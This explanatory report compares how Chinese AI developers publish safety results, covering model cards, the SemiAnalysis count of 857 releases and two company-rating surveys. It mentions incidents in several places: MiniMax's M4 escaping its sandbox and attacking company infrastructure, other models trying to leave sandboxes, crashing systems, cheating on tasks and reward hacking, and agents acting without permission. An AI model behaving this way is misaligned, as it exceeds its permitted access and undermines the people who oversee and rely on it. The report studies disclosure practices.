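| Qwen3.7-Max | Closed | General account of training, without size or architecture | Unsettled |
| Qwen3.8-Max (summer 2026) | Open | No technical report or model card when first reviewed in August | Unsettled |
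| Qwen4-Max (November 2026) | Closed | Launch post, with size and type of architecture | Three findings on launch day, without figures in news reports |

Open models are not consistently better documented than closed ones, even though users of open models have to provide their own safeguards. *Qwen3.7-Max Adds Speed and Power* reports that Alibaba disclosed neither the number of parameters nor the architecture of the closed Qwen3.7-Max. *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang* found no technical report or model card for the model's open successor, although customers could already pay to use it. As far as is known, the closed Qwen4-Max that followed came with the most safety information of the three.

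Anyone who downloads a model's published weights can count its parameters and examine its architecture, but the files contain no record of the safety tests. Even long technical reports can leave large gaps. The Qwen3 report says that Alibaba trained the models on 36 trillion tokens, or pieces of text, in 119 languages and dialects, but Stanford CRFM's *Alibaba Transparency Report* gives the company no credit for explaining how it acquired the data.

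Open or closed weights are thus a poor guide to whether Alibaba has published safety results. The year's events may be a better guide. Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max after months of alarming incidents with AI agents, and soon after Moonshot and Tencent had announced safeguards. Kiến Thức sees those two announcements as a sign of a shift toward greater transparency. That interpretation seems fair at least for Moonshot, which published a score.

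### ByteDance's Seed models

ByteDance develops its language models in a research unit called Seed. Yicai's *字节跳动正式发布Seed2.1* (2026) dates the launch of Seed2.1 to 23 June. ByteDance offered two versions, Pro and Turbo, to business customers through its cloud platform, and built the series into its Doubao chatbot and TRAE programming tool. ByteDance may have replaced Seed2.1 since.

杨 (2026), in *字节豆包Seed2.1 正式发布*, gives many of the launch scores, including a top result for the Pro version on GDPval, which measures how well a model does professional work. ByteDance also highlighted Agents' Last Exam, a test so new that developers had had little time to tune their models for it. ByteDance argued that this made the test a better measure of how a model handles unfamiliar tasks.

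The same argument applies to safety tests. A developer can train a model to refuse the prompts in a well-known benchmark without making it much safer on new ones, so a score on new prompts is better evidence of safety.

These launch scores measure capability, not safety. Until someone searches Seed2.1's model card, the obvious place for refusal or jailbreak results, it is unsettled whether ByteDance has published any for this model. The same is true of earlier Seed models and their cards. Because ByteDance sells Seed2.1 as an agent that handles files and uses other software, the search should also cover findings about its actions, such as how often it deletes something without permission.

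### ByteDance's new safety departments

ByteDance reorganized its safety work twice in 2026. In August it created a top-level department for AI data and safety under Wang Yinglei, a former TikTok executive, according to TechNode's *ByteDance reportedly forms new AI data and safety department* (2026). The department grew out of a data team and mainly collects, produces, cleans and checks training data. This work can affect safety, such as by removing dangerous material, but most of it concerns data quality.

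The October change was more directly about dangerous models. Seed set up a department called Model-Alignment & Preparedness under Yan Lin, who reports to Seed's head, Wu Yonghui. "Alignment" means getting a model to act in line with people's intentions and safety rules. The department took over Seed's Responsible AI team and some of the staff who worked on chat models, according to Lianhe Zaobao's *字节跳动设立AI安全与对齐部门 防范AI代理风险*. Besides alignment, it will work on agent safety and on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks.

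ByteDance Seed is recruiting ten researchers worldwide for its AI safety team. They will work in Beijing, Shanghai and San Jose, California, according to IT Masters Mag's *ByteDance crea equipo de seguridad de AI*. The News International's *China’s ByteDance makes major AI safety push with global hiring drive* reports that Seed has promised them computing power comparable to that of its frontier-model teams. If Seed keeps this promise, the computing power could matter more than the number of new staff, because testing a large agent on thousands of long tasks requires a lot of it.

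Chinese media describe Seed as the first leading AI laboratory in China to set up a separate department for safety and alignment. Lianhe Zaobao reports that Chinese developers have mostly treated this work as part of company-wide compliance. That may help to explain why they publish so little, since a compliance team writes mainly for the regulator and has done its job once the regulator accepts the filing.

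The new department is a promising sign, but creating it doesn't tell the public anything about the safety of any Seed model. Its tasks include developing safety evaluations and working with outside testers, so it should produce results that ByteDance could publish, though the reported plans don't include a promise to do so. The documents for ByteDance's next main model will be the first good chance to see whether the department has changed what the company discloses.

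### Tencent's Hy models and its safety framework

Tencent said in November that it had limited Hy4's cybersecurity training to defense, according to Kiến Thức. Alibaba made a similar claim about Qwen4-Max. Both claims leave it unclear how capable the models are of cyberattacks.

When Tencent announced Hy4, it promised system cards in the following days. Those cards may show what the defensive training achieved in the released version. Any results first published there would have come out after the launch, perhaps with the weights on 20 November. Hy4's entry remains unsettled until the cards are checked for such results.

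To find Tencent's earlier technical reports, it helps to search for "Hunyuan" and its Chinese name, 混元, as well as "Hy". The Straits Times, for example, calls the new model Hunyuan 4.

Tencent also has what Mint describes as an AI-safety framework covering data, algorithms and operations. Mint mentions no capability tests or thresholds of the kind that companies promised in Seoul, and the framework could just as well be a guide to running AI services securely. A reader could check whether it names a specific ability, such as building a working cyber attack, and a specific consequence, such as keeping the weights private.

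### MiniMax and M4

MiniMax's account of how M4 escaped its sandbox and attacked the company's infrastructure is the most striking safety finding that any of the six companies has published. Like DeepSeek's jailbreak rate for R1, it is more credible because it reflects badly on the company that published it.

The account would be more useful if it said what M4 had been told to do. An escape is evidence of skill if engineers had told M4 to break out as an exercise, but it is much more worrying if M4 was working on an ordinary task and broke out because the sandbox was in its way, since customers will give it ordinary tasks too. As with K3's crashes, readers also need to know how often it happened.

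MiniMax says it then reduced some of M4's cyber-security abilities, but it isn't known to have published scores from before and after the change. The obvious test is to run the public version in the same sandbox, with the same flaws, and count how often it escapes. MiniMax has promised safety reviews before it releases the weights. If it runs this test as part of those reviews, it could publish the result with the weights. The third-party reviewers' findings would be even more valuable.

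It is too early to say whether MiniMax usually reports such incidents, because M4 is only one release and it is not yet clear what the documents for the company's earlier M-series models contain.

### Baidu and StepFun

Baidu and StepFun have the least clear safety records of the six companies. Baidu helped write the national standard on content-safety tests and runs a public chatbot, so it very likely has test results for its main Ernie models. A search for them could start with the model card and any technical report for the open-weight Ernie 4.5. For StepFun, it could start with the cards and reports for its Step models.

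SemiAnalysis included Baidu and StepFun in its count, but The Indian Express gives only totals for all nine developers. Those totals don't show whether either company published any of the safety results that SemiAnalysis found.

### The six companies compared

| Company | Latest main model | Relevant documents | Kinds of safety result | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Qwen4-Max | Launch post, governance page | Expert review of cyber safety, uplift evaluation, secure-code test | Launch day |
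| ByteDance | Seed2.1, unless since replaced | Launch post, model card | Unsettled | – |
| Tencent | Hy4 | Launch post, promised system cards, company safety framework | Unsettled | System cards due after launch |
| Baidu | Not confirmed | Ernie model cards and reports | Unsettled | – |
| MiniMax | M4 | Launch announcement | Account of a sandbox escape and attack | Around launch |
| StepFun | Not confirmed | Step model cards and reports | Unsettled | – |

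The only gap well established for all six developers is in published dangerous-capability tests. According to SemiAnalysis, by 15 September 2026 no major Chinese developer had released a leading text model with published tests that covered cyber attacks, biological risks and loss of control.

The autumn launches have narrowed that gap a little. Alibaba's findings on Qwen4-Max cover cyber attacks and other dangerous tasks, probably including biological ones, and MiniMax's incident involves both hacking and loss of control. Neither company is known to have published test results in all three areas.

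## How many releases carry safety results: the count of 857 models

The tables for Z.ai, Moonshot and Alibaba cover only the companies' main models, and many entries are unsettled, so they can't show how often Chinese developers publish safety results overall. SemiAnalysis tried to measure this across 857 releases and found a published safety result for 31 of them, or 3.6%. Reuters reported the study on 9 October 2026, and the figure soon appeared in headlines such as China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026).

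Most of the 857 releases are probably sizes and versions of a much smaller number of models, though readers could easily take the headline to mean 857 separate products. The percentage depends heavily on how SemiAnalysis treated these sizes and versions.

### How SemiAnalysis counted

The study covers releases from 2021 to 15 September 2026. Arab48 reports that 741 were product models and 116 were research models. For each one, the researchers recorded when it first appeared in public, what license it had and whether people could download the weights. They then searched model cards, launch notes and technical reports for a safety result.

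To count, a safety result had to be a figure or a substantive finding about a named model. According to The Indian Express, the qualifying subjects were harmful output, jailbreak resistance, toxicity (insulting or hateful language), privacy, refusals and dangerous capabilities. One result on one of these subjects was apparently enough, so a model with a single toxicity score would count as much as R1 with its 12-page safety report. For some of the 31 releases, the only safety result may have been one line in a table of benchmarks.

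SemiAnalysis credited a result only to the model the developer had tested. If Alibaba tested the largest model in a family and published the score, the smaller models still counted as having no result.

SemiAnalysis has the models' release dates and licenses, so it could compare early models with recent ones, or open models with closed ones. The Reuters story gives only totals, with no breakdown by company, year or type of model. Leaving out the research models would raise the rate to only 4.2%, even if all 31 results belonged to product models.

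### The results

| Group | Releases | Share of all 857 |
|---|---|---|
| Safety result available at or before launch | 9 | 1.1% |
| Safety result published after launch | 22 | 2.6% |
| No safety disclosure found | 813 | 94.9% |
| Unexplained | 13 | 1.5% |

Reuters reports the 31, the nine and the 813, and the other two figures come from subtraction. Developers published more than two-thirds of the results after launch, as DeepSeek did for R1. Only about one release in 95 had a published safety result on launch day.

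Neither Reuters nor Arab48 explains the 13 releases left over. Reuters says a result counted only if it "could be matched to a specific model", so SemiAnalysis may have found some results that it couldn't match. For example, a developer might have published one score for a whole model family without saying which model it had tested. General safety claims are a less likely explanation, because far more than 13 releases probably came with a sentence about safety training. If all 13 had counted as disclosures, the rate would have been 5.1%, which would matter to anyone reproducing the study but would barely change the overall picture.

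Some news reports also confuse the count. 聯合新聞網's *路透：中國AI開發商僅對3.6%已發表模型公布安全測試*, a Taiwanese report on the Reuters story, says that "another" nine models had results at or before launch, which would bring the total to 40 releases, or 4.7%. In the English version, Reuters writes that nine had "such results" by launch, which makes them part of the 31.

### What counts as a release

The nine companies averaged about 95 releases each over the period, or roughly 17 a year. No company builds that many flagship models, but a developer can publish one model in several sizes, as a base version not yet trained to follow instructions, as a chat version, and in compressed form for smaller computers. It may also revise each of these a few months later. Arab48 mentions sizes and versions but not compressed copies, and counting those separately could add many releases for a company like Alibaba.

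An invented example shows how much this matters. Company A launches a main model with a full safety report, along with nine variants that have no results of their own. Company B launches two main models without variants and publishes a result for one. Company C launches the same ten models as A under a single name, and the researchers count them as one release.

| Invented company | Releases counted | Releases with a result | Rate by release | Rate by main model |
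|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 1 | 10% | 100% |
| B | 2 | 1 | 50% | 50% |
| C | 1 | 1 | 100% | 100% |

Counted by release, A looks much worse than B, although A published safety results for its only main model and B published none for one of its two main models. A and C did the same safety work, but A's rate is 10% and C's is 100%.

According to Arab48, SemiAnalysis warned against using the rates to rank the companies on safety because the companies name model sizes and versions differently. A company could also raise its rate by releasing fewer variants, without running more tests. Even with a perfect way of counting releases, the rates wouldn't rank companies by safety, because a terrible score, such as R1's on jailbreaks, counts as much as a good one.

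The R1 launch is a real case similar to company A's. DeepSeek released eight models that day and eventually published safety results only for R1, so its rate is 12.5% if every release counts and 100% if only the main model does.

Chinese regulators instead count registered products and algorithms. According to ChinaTalk's *Making Money in Chinese AI Safety*, Alibaba has 67 on the official list and DeepSeek has three. DeepSeek released more than six models on R1's launch day, so a disclosure rate per filing would be very different from SemiAnalysis's rate.

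### Whether untested variants should count

A strict rule makes sense where sister models differ as much as R1 and V3 did under jailbreaks.

The rule is harsher on near-copies. A compressed version usually behaves much like the original, so a developer could reasonably argue that the original's results give users a good idea of what to expect. But compression can make a model less likely to refuse harmful requests, and retesting it would take little effort.

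Whether one model's result carries over to its sister models also depends on what the developer tested. If the largest model in a family trained the same way can't build a working cyber attack, a sister model a tenth of its size very probably can't either, because the largest is usually the most capable. Refusal rates don't carry over this way, because a small model can be easier to jailbreak than a large one. SemiAnalysis's rule is therefore most reasonable for refusals and jailbreaks, and strictest for dangerous capabilities.

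The rule alone probably doesn't explain why the rate is so low. For the 31 results to cover all 857 releases, each would have to cover a family of about 28 models. Alibaba's Qwen3 series had eight language models. If each result covered a separate family of that size, the 31 results would cover 248 releases, or 29% of the total.

The largest Qwen families may well reach 28 releases if each compressed copy counts as one. But smaller developers tend to put their computing power into a single flagship model, so families that large are probably not typical. The strict rule probably lowers the rate a great deal, but it is probably not the main reason most releases have no result.

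In a much smaller comparison from 2025, Meinhardt and colleagues noted a dedicated safety section for one of four model families, or 25%, about seven times SemiAnalysis's figure. Four families are far too few for a reliable estimate, and safety results can appear outside a dedicated section. But the two figures are compatible, because a company can test one model in a family and leave its many variants untested.

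Another option would be to weight each release by how many people use it. If the 31 releases with results included the most popular models, most people might be using a model that has a safety result, even though most releases don't have one. Hugging Face's download counts would allow a rough version of this for open models, but they miss people who use a company's own app and don't show how many people each copy serves.

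### One percentage for almost six years

SemiAnalysis's count begins in 2021, the year before ChatGPT made chatbots popular. Few developers anywhere published jailbreak tests for language models then, so the early releases probably pull down the average. A single percentage for the whole period could hide a recent improvement. For example, if the companies had published results for none of 700 releases before 2026 and for 31 of 157 releases in 2026, the overall rate would still be 3.6%, but the rate for 2026 would be almost 20%.

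Developers may instead have published most of the 31 results with older models and then stopped, as DeepSeek seemed to do when it launched V3.2. A table of results by year would show which happened, and would be far more useful than the total for judging what to expect from the next release.

The most recent models also had less time to acquire a result. R1's result came out almost eight months after launch, whereas a model released at the end of August 2026 had less than six weeks before Reuters reported the study. The figure of 31 will therefore probably rise even if no company changes its habits. The share of models with results at launch, 1.1%, is more stable because results published later don't affect it. It is also more relevant to users who have to choose a model when it comes out.

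### Results that are easy to miss

The safety results for some models, including V3, GLM-5.2 and apparently Qwen3-4B, appear only in other models' documents. SemiAnalysis may have missed such results if it searched only each model's own documents.

GLM-5.2 also has results on one subject and none on another. CAISI noted that Z.ai had reported no results for agent security, which covers attempts to take over an agent by hiding instructions in an email, a calendar event or a document. SemiAnalysis could correctly count GLM-5.2 as a disclosure because of its cyber scores, but a company that wants the model to manage its employees' email would lack the result it most needs.

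Findings about agents can also be hard to classify. Colville's *If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity* reviews technical papers that report cheating and system crashes. None of the subjects on SemiAnalysis's list, as The Indian Express gives it, clearly covers these findings. SemiAnalysis may have counted them under dangerous capabilities or left them out.

Colville also cites a June paper by Alibaba's Qwen team on how to reward coding agents reliably. The team concluded that reward hacking is inevitable when developers keep training a model toward an imperfect goal. That conclusion wouldn't count as a disclosure unless the paper also reported how a particular release behaved.

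Even if SemiAnalysis missed several safety results, its rate would not be far off. The rate would reach 10% only if it had missed 55, almost twice as many as it found.

A search of public documents cannot find results that companies keep private. ChinaTalk describes a safety assessment report of more than 100 pages for the filing procedure, and cites the Wall Street Journal's account of databases with 20,000 to 70,000 test questions. A company may well have prepared such a report for a service whose model is among the 813 releases without a public result.

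A count like this misses some tests, such as those by the state think tank CAICT. In July 2025 CAICT released evaluations of 15 models, nine from Alibaba, four from Zhipu and two from DeepSeek. It rated two of them high-risk, nine medium-risk, three low-risk and one "controllable". But it anonymized most of the results, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*, so someone who uses one of these models may not be able to find out how it did. SemiAnalysis searched the kinds of document that developers publish, so even named results might have counted only if the developer had repeated them.

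### Tests for cyber, biological and loss-of-control risks

SemiAnalysis claimed that no major Chinese developer had released a frontier text model with published tests covering cyber, biological and loss-of-control risks. That claim doesn't depend on how SemiAnalysis counted releases, because a single flagship model with all three kinds of test would disprove it, however many compressed copies Alibaba publishes. It is also easier to check than the percentage, because it requires searching the documents for a few dozen leading models instead of 857 releases.

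The word "and" affects whether the claim is true. 聯合新聞網 reported it with "or", which would mean that no major developer had published tests for any of the three risks. That was false by mid-August, when Z.ai published GLM-5.3's results on CyberGym and on two tests of the model's ability to build attacks. With "and", the claim is consistent with those results, because Z.ai isn't known to have published biological or loss-of-control tests for the model.

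Moonshot came closest to a loss-of-control finding when it described how K3 crashed the company's systems, but that account reports an incident during development. In a test, the developer would give the model a fixed set of tasks and count how often it tried to get around a restriction, so that others could compare the rate with the next model's. A strict reading of the claim would require something like this for each of the three risks, though a lenient reading might accept an incident report for one of them.

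"Major" and "frontier" are also open to interpretation. If a developer published all three tests for a strong but not leading model, SemiAnalysis could say that it wasn't a frontier model. Colville's review included Xiaomi, which isn't among the nine companies in the count. The claim is best read as SemiAnalysis's judgment of the record up to 15 September, but it is specific enough that a developer could refute it with one document.

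The broad claim also leaves out differences between companies. The newsletter Inferential Gap (2026) wrote in August that Z.ai had made two of the most significant moves on frontier safety by any Chinese developer, both within little more than a month. Yet Z.ai's GLM-5.3 adds at most one to the total of 31, no more than a small research model with a single toxicity score would. The count measures how common disclosure is, so the content of each disclosure needs separate study.

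### Why there is no American figure to compare

SemiAnalysis gave no comparable figure for American developers, so the 3.6% can't be fairly compared with the record of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which publish long system cards. Reuters says only that these three have published safety documents for "some major frontier-model launches". A fair comparison would need a list of every American release since 2021, including small open models, minor updates and research versions, and would have to apply the same rule that a main model's result doesn't cover its variants.

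Google, for example, releases open Gemma models in several sizes alongside its Gemini flagships. Comparing Gemini's system cards with all 857 Chinese releases would set one side's best-documented products against everything the other side released. If all American releases were counted too, the American rate would probably still be higher, because the leading companies regularly publish safety results with their flagships. But it would be well below 100% if many of their variants had no results of their own. Comparing only flagships from the same months, and counting only results available on launch day, would be much easier and would tell customers more.

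Legal differences don't fully explain why American companies publish more. China's rules don't require developers to publish test results, but Colville notes that the US has no comprehensive federal disclosure requirement either, yet OpenAI and Anthropic reported several serious incidents involving their agents. Commercial pressure, habit and what competitors publish probably matter too.

Colville adds that many Chinese developers have no whistleblower policy. This makes it riskier for an employee to reveal a bad test result that the company has kept private.

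The Reuters story doesn't include comments from any of the nine companies. A company that thinks the count understates its record could publish a list of its releases with a link to the safety results for each. SemiAnalysis could publish a similar list of its 31 disclosures and the 13 unexplained releases, so that others could correct mistakes and recalculate the rate by main model.

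## How company-level surveys rate the Chinese developers

While SemiAnalysis counted releases, two surveys grade whole companies. The Future of Life Institute, the US nonprofit that looked for published safety frameworks in 2025, runs the AI Safety Index, which rates how well companies manage risk. A Stanford-led group of university researchers runs the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which rates how much companies disclose. (A foundation model is a large general model on which people build products.) Both surveys give Chinese developers low marks and some American and European developers lower ones.

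Most of the nine developers in the SemiAnalysis count appear in neither survey. The Safety Index grades Z.ai, Alibaba and DeepSeek, and the Transparency Index scores only Alibaba and DeepSeek. Moonshot has no grade in either, although it published cyber scores for K3.1 Pro.

### How the AI Safety Index produces a grade

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), which came out in December, graded eight companies on 35 indicators. The July edition, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), added the French developer Mistral and two indicators, on serious safety incidents and military use. Both editions follow the same procedure:

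1. The institute's staff collect public documents up to a cut-off date, 8 November 2025 for the December edition and 3 June 2026 for the summer one.
2. They send each company a questionnaire about matters that companies rarely publish.
3. They sort the evidence into grading sheets, with an entry for each company under each indicator.
4. Outside experts read the sheets and give each company a letter grade in each of six domains. Eight experts took part in December and seven in summer.
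5. The institute averages the experts' grades within each domain, then averages the six domains.

Each expert decides which indicators matter most within a domain, and some don't grade every domain. The institute keeps individual grades confidential. Outsiders can read the evidence but can't trace a grade to a particular document.

Each letter grade stands for a number, from 4.3 for an A+ down to 0 for an F. A company seems to get the highest grade whose value its score reaches, so a small difference in score can change the grade. In December DeepSeek scored 1.02 and got a D, while Alibaba scored 0.98 and got a D-.

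### The grades for Z.ai, Alibaba and DeepSeek

The table shows the December grade followed by the summer one.

| Domain | What it covers | Z.ai | Alibaba | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Dangerous-capability tests, outside checks | D+, F | D, F | D, F |
| Current harms | Safety benchmarks, privacy, incidents | D, C- | D+, C- | D+, D- |
| Safety frameworks | Published rules for handling severe risks | D-, D- | F, D- | F, F |
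| Existential safety | Plans for controlling far more capable AI | F, F | F, F | F, F |
| Governance and accountability | Company structure, whistleblowing | D, F | D+, D- | D, F |
| Information sharing | Technical openness, voluntary codes, policy | C-, D | D+, D | C-, D- |
| Overall | Average of the six | D (1.12), D- (0.88) | D- (0.98), D- (0.87) | D (1.02), F (0.47) |

All three companies' scores fell, but part of the drop may come from the survey itself. Two experts left the panel, one joined, and the panel assessed newer models. Alibaba's drop of 0.11 points is too small to mean much. DeepSeek's drop of 0.55 is harder to explain this way, because the company's grades fell in four domains and were already an F in the other two.

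xAI from the US, DeepSeek from China and Mistral from Europe all failed overall in summer. The Future of Life Institute concluded that inadequate safety is a global problem rather than a regional one. That fits the lower half of the ranking, where Z.ai and Alibaba finished ahead of xAI and Mistral. The upper half does have a regional pattern, since American-owned companies took the first four places, though even the leader, Anthropic, got only a C+.

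### What the reviewers had in front of them

In the summer, the Future of Life Institute gave all three Chinese companies failing grades in risk assessment, the domain that depends most on published tests. It assessed DeepSeek on V4, Alibaba on Qwen3.5-Max and Z.ai on GLM-5. The grading sheet lists "Not Mentioned" for both V4 and Qwen3.5-Max under biological and chemical risk and under cyber risk. As of early June, when V4 was still in preview, the institute had found no published results from DeepSeek on either subject.

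Under biological and chemical risk, the sheet records that Z.ai released the same version of GLM-5 that it had used in its final safety evaluations, but gave no details of those evaluations. This information may have come from the questionnaire. If it is right, Z.ai tested GLM-5 and kept the results private, which a search of public documents alone could not have established.

Under cyber risk, the institute's sheet lists the 43.2% CyberGym score from GLM-5's technical report but doesn't count it, on the grounds that it is unrelated to risk assessment. SemiAnalysis' looser definition would probably count the score because it is a specific result on a dangerous capability. By that definition, Z.ai published a cyber result for GLM-5 in February, none for GLM-5.2 at its release in June, and several for GLM-5.3 in August. The institute's stricter view is also defensible, because Z.ai has never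 said what score would lead it to hold a model back.

Z.ai and Alibaba did best in the current harms domain, where each got a C-, compared with Meta's D-. Much of the evidence in that domain comes from benchmarks such as Stanford's HELM Safety, whose scores don't depend on what a developer chooses to publish. The reviewers found that Alibaba's model did better on these benchmarks than they had expected. They also credited Alibaba with being more open than its peers about its models' tendency to misbehave, and with responding properly after one of its agents acted without permission.

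A company can have mediocre results on outside benchmarks and still fail for what it discloses about its own tests. Because the overall grade averages the two, the domain grades are a better guide to disclosure.

### The questionnaire and its weight

Z.ai was the only Chinese company to answer the questionnaire, and it did so for both editions. Alibaba and DeepSeek did not answer either time. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind answered both times, xAI answered only in December, and Meta answered only in summer.

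According to the Future of Life Institute, the summer questionnaire had 35 questions. Almost half were about whistleblowing, and the rest covered outside testing, the use of new models inside the company, and safety teams. A company that doesn't reply loses the chance to supply this evidence and also scores lower on an indicator that records who replied. Z.ai replied but scored only 0.01 points higher than Alibaba.

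The December edition of the Future of Life Institute's survey praised Z.ai for letting outside evaluators publish their findings without censorship and for its willingness to defer to outside authorities in an emergency. The summer edition was more critical. It gave Z.ai, Alibaba and DeepSeek identical advice, which described deferring entirely to government guidance as "complete passivity" and attributed their ratings largely to Chinese regulation rather than their own leadership on safety. The two editions don't quite contradict each other, because a company can cooperate with the authorities in an emergency and still have plans of its own.

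All three companies were also advised to publish a safety framework, which could noticeably raise their grades. Each domain counts for a sixth of the overall score. If DeepSeek published a framework that earned a C-, the grade Meta received in that domain, DeepSeek's overall score would rise from 0.47 to as much as 0.75, enough for a D-, even if it published no new test results.

The Future of Life Institute says it often can't tell whether a company has poor safety practices or just discloses little about them, and that it has to assume companies' official reports are truthful. An F in risk assessment therefore means the reviewers saw very little evidence of good testing. The summer grades also predate Z.ai's staged release of GLM-5.3 and Alibaba's findings on Qwen4-Max, so they describe the companies as of spring 2026.

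### How the Transparency Index counts

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) uses a narrower measure, which is whether a company has made specific facts about its flagship model public. It has 100 indicators, each worth one point if the company discloses the information, however good or bad the published result. Thirty-four indicators cover the ingredients of the model, such as data and computing power, 30 cover the model itself, and 36 cover how people use it and what rules apply.

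Two researchers scored each indicator separately. They agreed on 89.4% of the 1,300 decisions and settled the rest by discussion. Each company then had a week to respond to its draft scores. This stage raised the average score by almost ten points, so companies that respond have an advantage.

The scoring can be strict. DeepSeek says it trained V3, the basis of R1, on web pages and e-books, and that it licenses some data from other companies. Stanford CRFM, the center behind the index, did not give DeepSeek the point for explaining how it acquires data, because DeepSeek had not made clear whether it collected the public material itself or took it from existing datasets. DeepSeek also missed a point because it had not named its web crawler, the program that gathers pages for training. Someone had asked for the name on DeepSeek's GitHub page and received no answer.

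Wan and colleagues contacted 23 companies, and seven agreed to report on themselves. Alibaba and DeepSeek were not among them, so the researchers compiled reports on both from public documents, with help from a Chinese-speaking colleague and an AI agent. For Alibaba, the agent found information that the human team had missed for 16 indicators, and the team found information that the agent had missed for another 16. Since specialists working for weeks overlooked that much, a single reader who finds no safety result may have missed one that was published.

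Z.ai did not reply to the invitation, and Baidu and another Chinese developer, 01.AI, declined it. None of the three has a score, and readers could easily mistake this for a low score.

### The scores and the risk indicators

Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) gives DeepSeek 32 points and Alibaba 26, against an average of 41. IBM came first with 95, and xAI and the image company Midjourney tied for last with 14. The table shows scores for some of the indicator groups that make up the totals, as percentages of the available points.

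| Group | Indicators | Alibaba (Qwen3) | DeepSeek (R1) | Average of 13 companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model information | 4 | 75 | 75 | 38 |
| Computing power | 9 | 11 | 44 | 26 |
| Risks | 5 | 0 | 20 | 32 |
| Model mitigations | 5 | 0 | 20 | 37 |
| Monitoring after launch | 7 | 0 | 0 | 43 |
| Acceptable use policy | 5 | 60 | 60 | 69 |

Both companies describe their models' design well and their risks badly.

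The five risk indicators ask whether the developer:

- lists the risks it considered
- evaluates risks before release and publishes the results at release
- provides the code and prompts needed to repeat the evaluation
- names the outside bodies that tested the model before release
- names the parties it hired to evaluate risks.

DeepSeek earned one of these points and Alibaba none. Wan and colleagues report that nine companies listed the risks they considered, and only nine scored above zero in this group, so DeepSeek's point must be for listing risks. R1's safety report came out too late to earn the point for publishing results at release.

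Few other companies earned that point. Twelve of the 13 published tests of what their models could do, but only AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI published risk results at launch, while Google and Meta did not. Wan and colleagues suggest this is because good capability scores help to sell a model, whereas risk results could be used against the developer in court. Stanford's AI Index 2026, a separate yearly report on the field, also found that most frontier developers report few safety benchmarks, whatever their country.

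The mitigation indicators cover what a developer did to make its model safer and whether that worked. DeepSeek got a point for describing its measures, but only Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI published evidence that theirs worked. Alibaba and DeepSeek were among the companies that had not published risk thresholds, the levels of danger at which a developer would add safeguards or cancel a release.

Disclosure also got worse elsewhere. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI Is on the Decline* reports that the average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, and that Meta's fell from 60 to 31. Some of the decline comes from tougher criteria, since the researchers had rewritten most of the indicators. DeepSeek, in the index for the first time, scored one point higher than Meta.

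### DeepSeek in both surveys

The Transparency Index and the Safety Index, both published in December 2025, ranked DeepSeek and xAI in opposite order. DeepSeek scored more than twice as many points as xAI in the Transparency Index, while xAI scored slightly higher in the Safety Index, with 1.17 to DeepSeek's 1.02.

Much of DeepSeek's lead in the Transparency Index comes from disclosures unrelated to safety. It disclosed how long R1's final training run took, which chips it used, who provided them, and how it divided its computing power among teams. Only IBM and Writer, a US company that sells AI to businesses, scored higher on computing power. DeepSeek also earned three of the four points for basic information about the model, while OpenAI and Google earned none.

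The Safety Index has no indicator for any of this, but it does have a domain for safety frameworks, in which xAI got a D+ for the framework it had published and DeepSeek got an F. The Transparency Index's total score is useful to a researcher who wants to know how R1 was built, but only its five risk indicators, out of 100, help someone decide whether R1 is safe to run.

The December Safety Index also advised DeepSeek to publish "basic model evaluations", although *Nature* had published R1's safety report more than seven weeks before the index's cut-off date. The Future of Life Institute may have given the report little weight because the index's risk domain concentrates on dangerous capabilities, which DeepSeek had not tested in the report. That seems too harsh, since measuring how often jailbreaks succeed is surely a basic evaluation.

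### What technical papers admit about incidents

Readers can learn little from survey grades about what has gone wrong during development. Colville's October 2026 review of Chinese technical papers covers some of these problems. He found reports of cheating and system crashes at developers such as Z.ai and Moonshot, but none of an agent breaking out of a properly secured sandbox or causing a security incident at another organization. No outside tester had produced evidence of such a case either.

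MiniMax's account of M4's escape has since changed this assessment. The damage was apparently limited to MiniMax's own infrastructure, so Colville's finding about other organizations still stands.

The account is also surprising because Colville had named MiniMax the most opaque of the developers he studied. In its posts on M2 and M3, MiniMax was candid about how its models cheated when writing mathematical proofs or learning to act as realistic chatbots, but it didn't mention whether they tried to leave their sandboxes. Less than two months after his article, MiniMax reported the most serious incident of the group. It may have become more open, or M4 may have been its first model to do something of this kind.

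In late September, Alibaba's AI division published a paper comparing Qwen3.8 with models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Z.ai. Colville reports that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 was the most likely to try to leave the sandbox in search of answers, and that Qwen3.8 also tried. The researchers didn't measure how often the attempts succeeded.

Alibaba stood to benefit from the result about its competitor, so that result needs an independent check. The finding about its own model is more credible and counts as a safety disclosure for Qwen3.8.

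The papers are still a poor guide to how many incidents happen. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on it by OpenAI's agents before OpenAI published its own account. Colville argues that developers and victims in China are less likely to disclose an incident publicly because the rules require them to report only to the authorities, and he warns against mistaking technical papers for a reliable incident-reporting system. He also says that public information about emergencies of all kinds has declined under Xi Jinping.

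### The industry's reply

In February 2026, Chinese industry insiders answered criticism of their companies' safety work. According to The Star's *Chinese AI firms defend safety practices, push back on Western criticism*, they said that Chinese companies reduce AI risks in their own way, that cultural context is important, and that nobody should judge the companies by Western standards.

The reply is strongest against the Safety Index's information sharing domain. Four of its ten indicators measure whether a company took part in a particular initiative: the G7's reporting scheme, the EU's Code of Practice, the Seoul commitments, or an October 2025 statement calling for a halt to superintelligence development until scientists agree it can be controlled. China is not a member of the G7 or the EU. No indicator measures whether a company follows China's AI Safety Governance Framework.

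The objection also has some merit for the domains on safety frameworks and whistleblowing, where companies score higher for setting their own rules. Chinese companies more often follow rules and standards set by the state. The Future of Life Institute concedes that a fair comparison is "challenging" and that the scarcity of voluntary commitments in China may partly reflect different expectations. It therefore gives its reviewers a summary of the relevant Chinese rules for each domain. The reviewers take these rules into account, and in December they praised China's binding requirements on labeling AI-generated content and reporting incidents.

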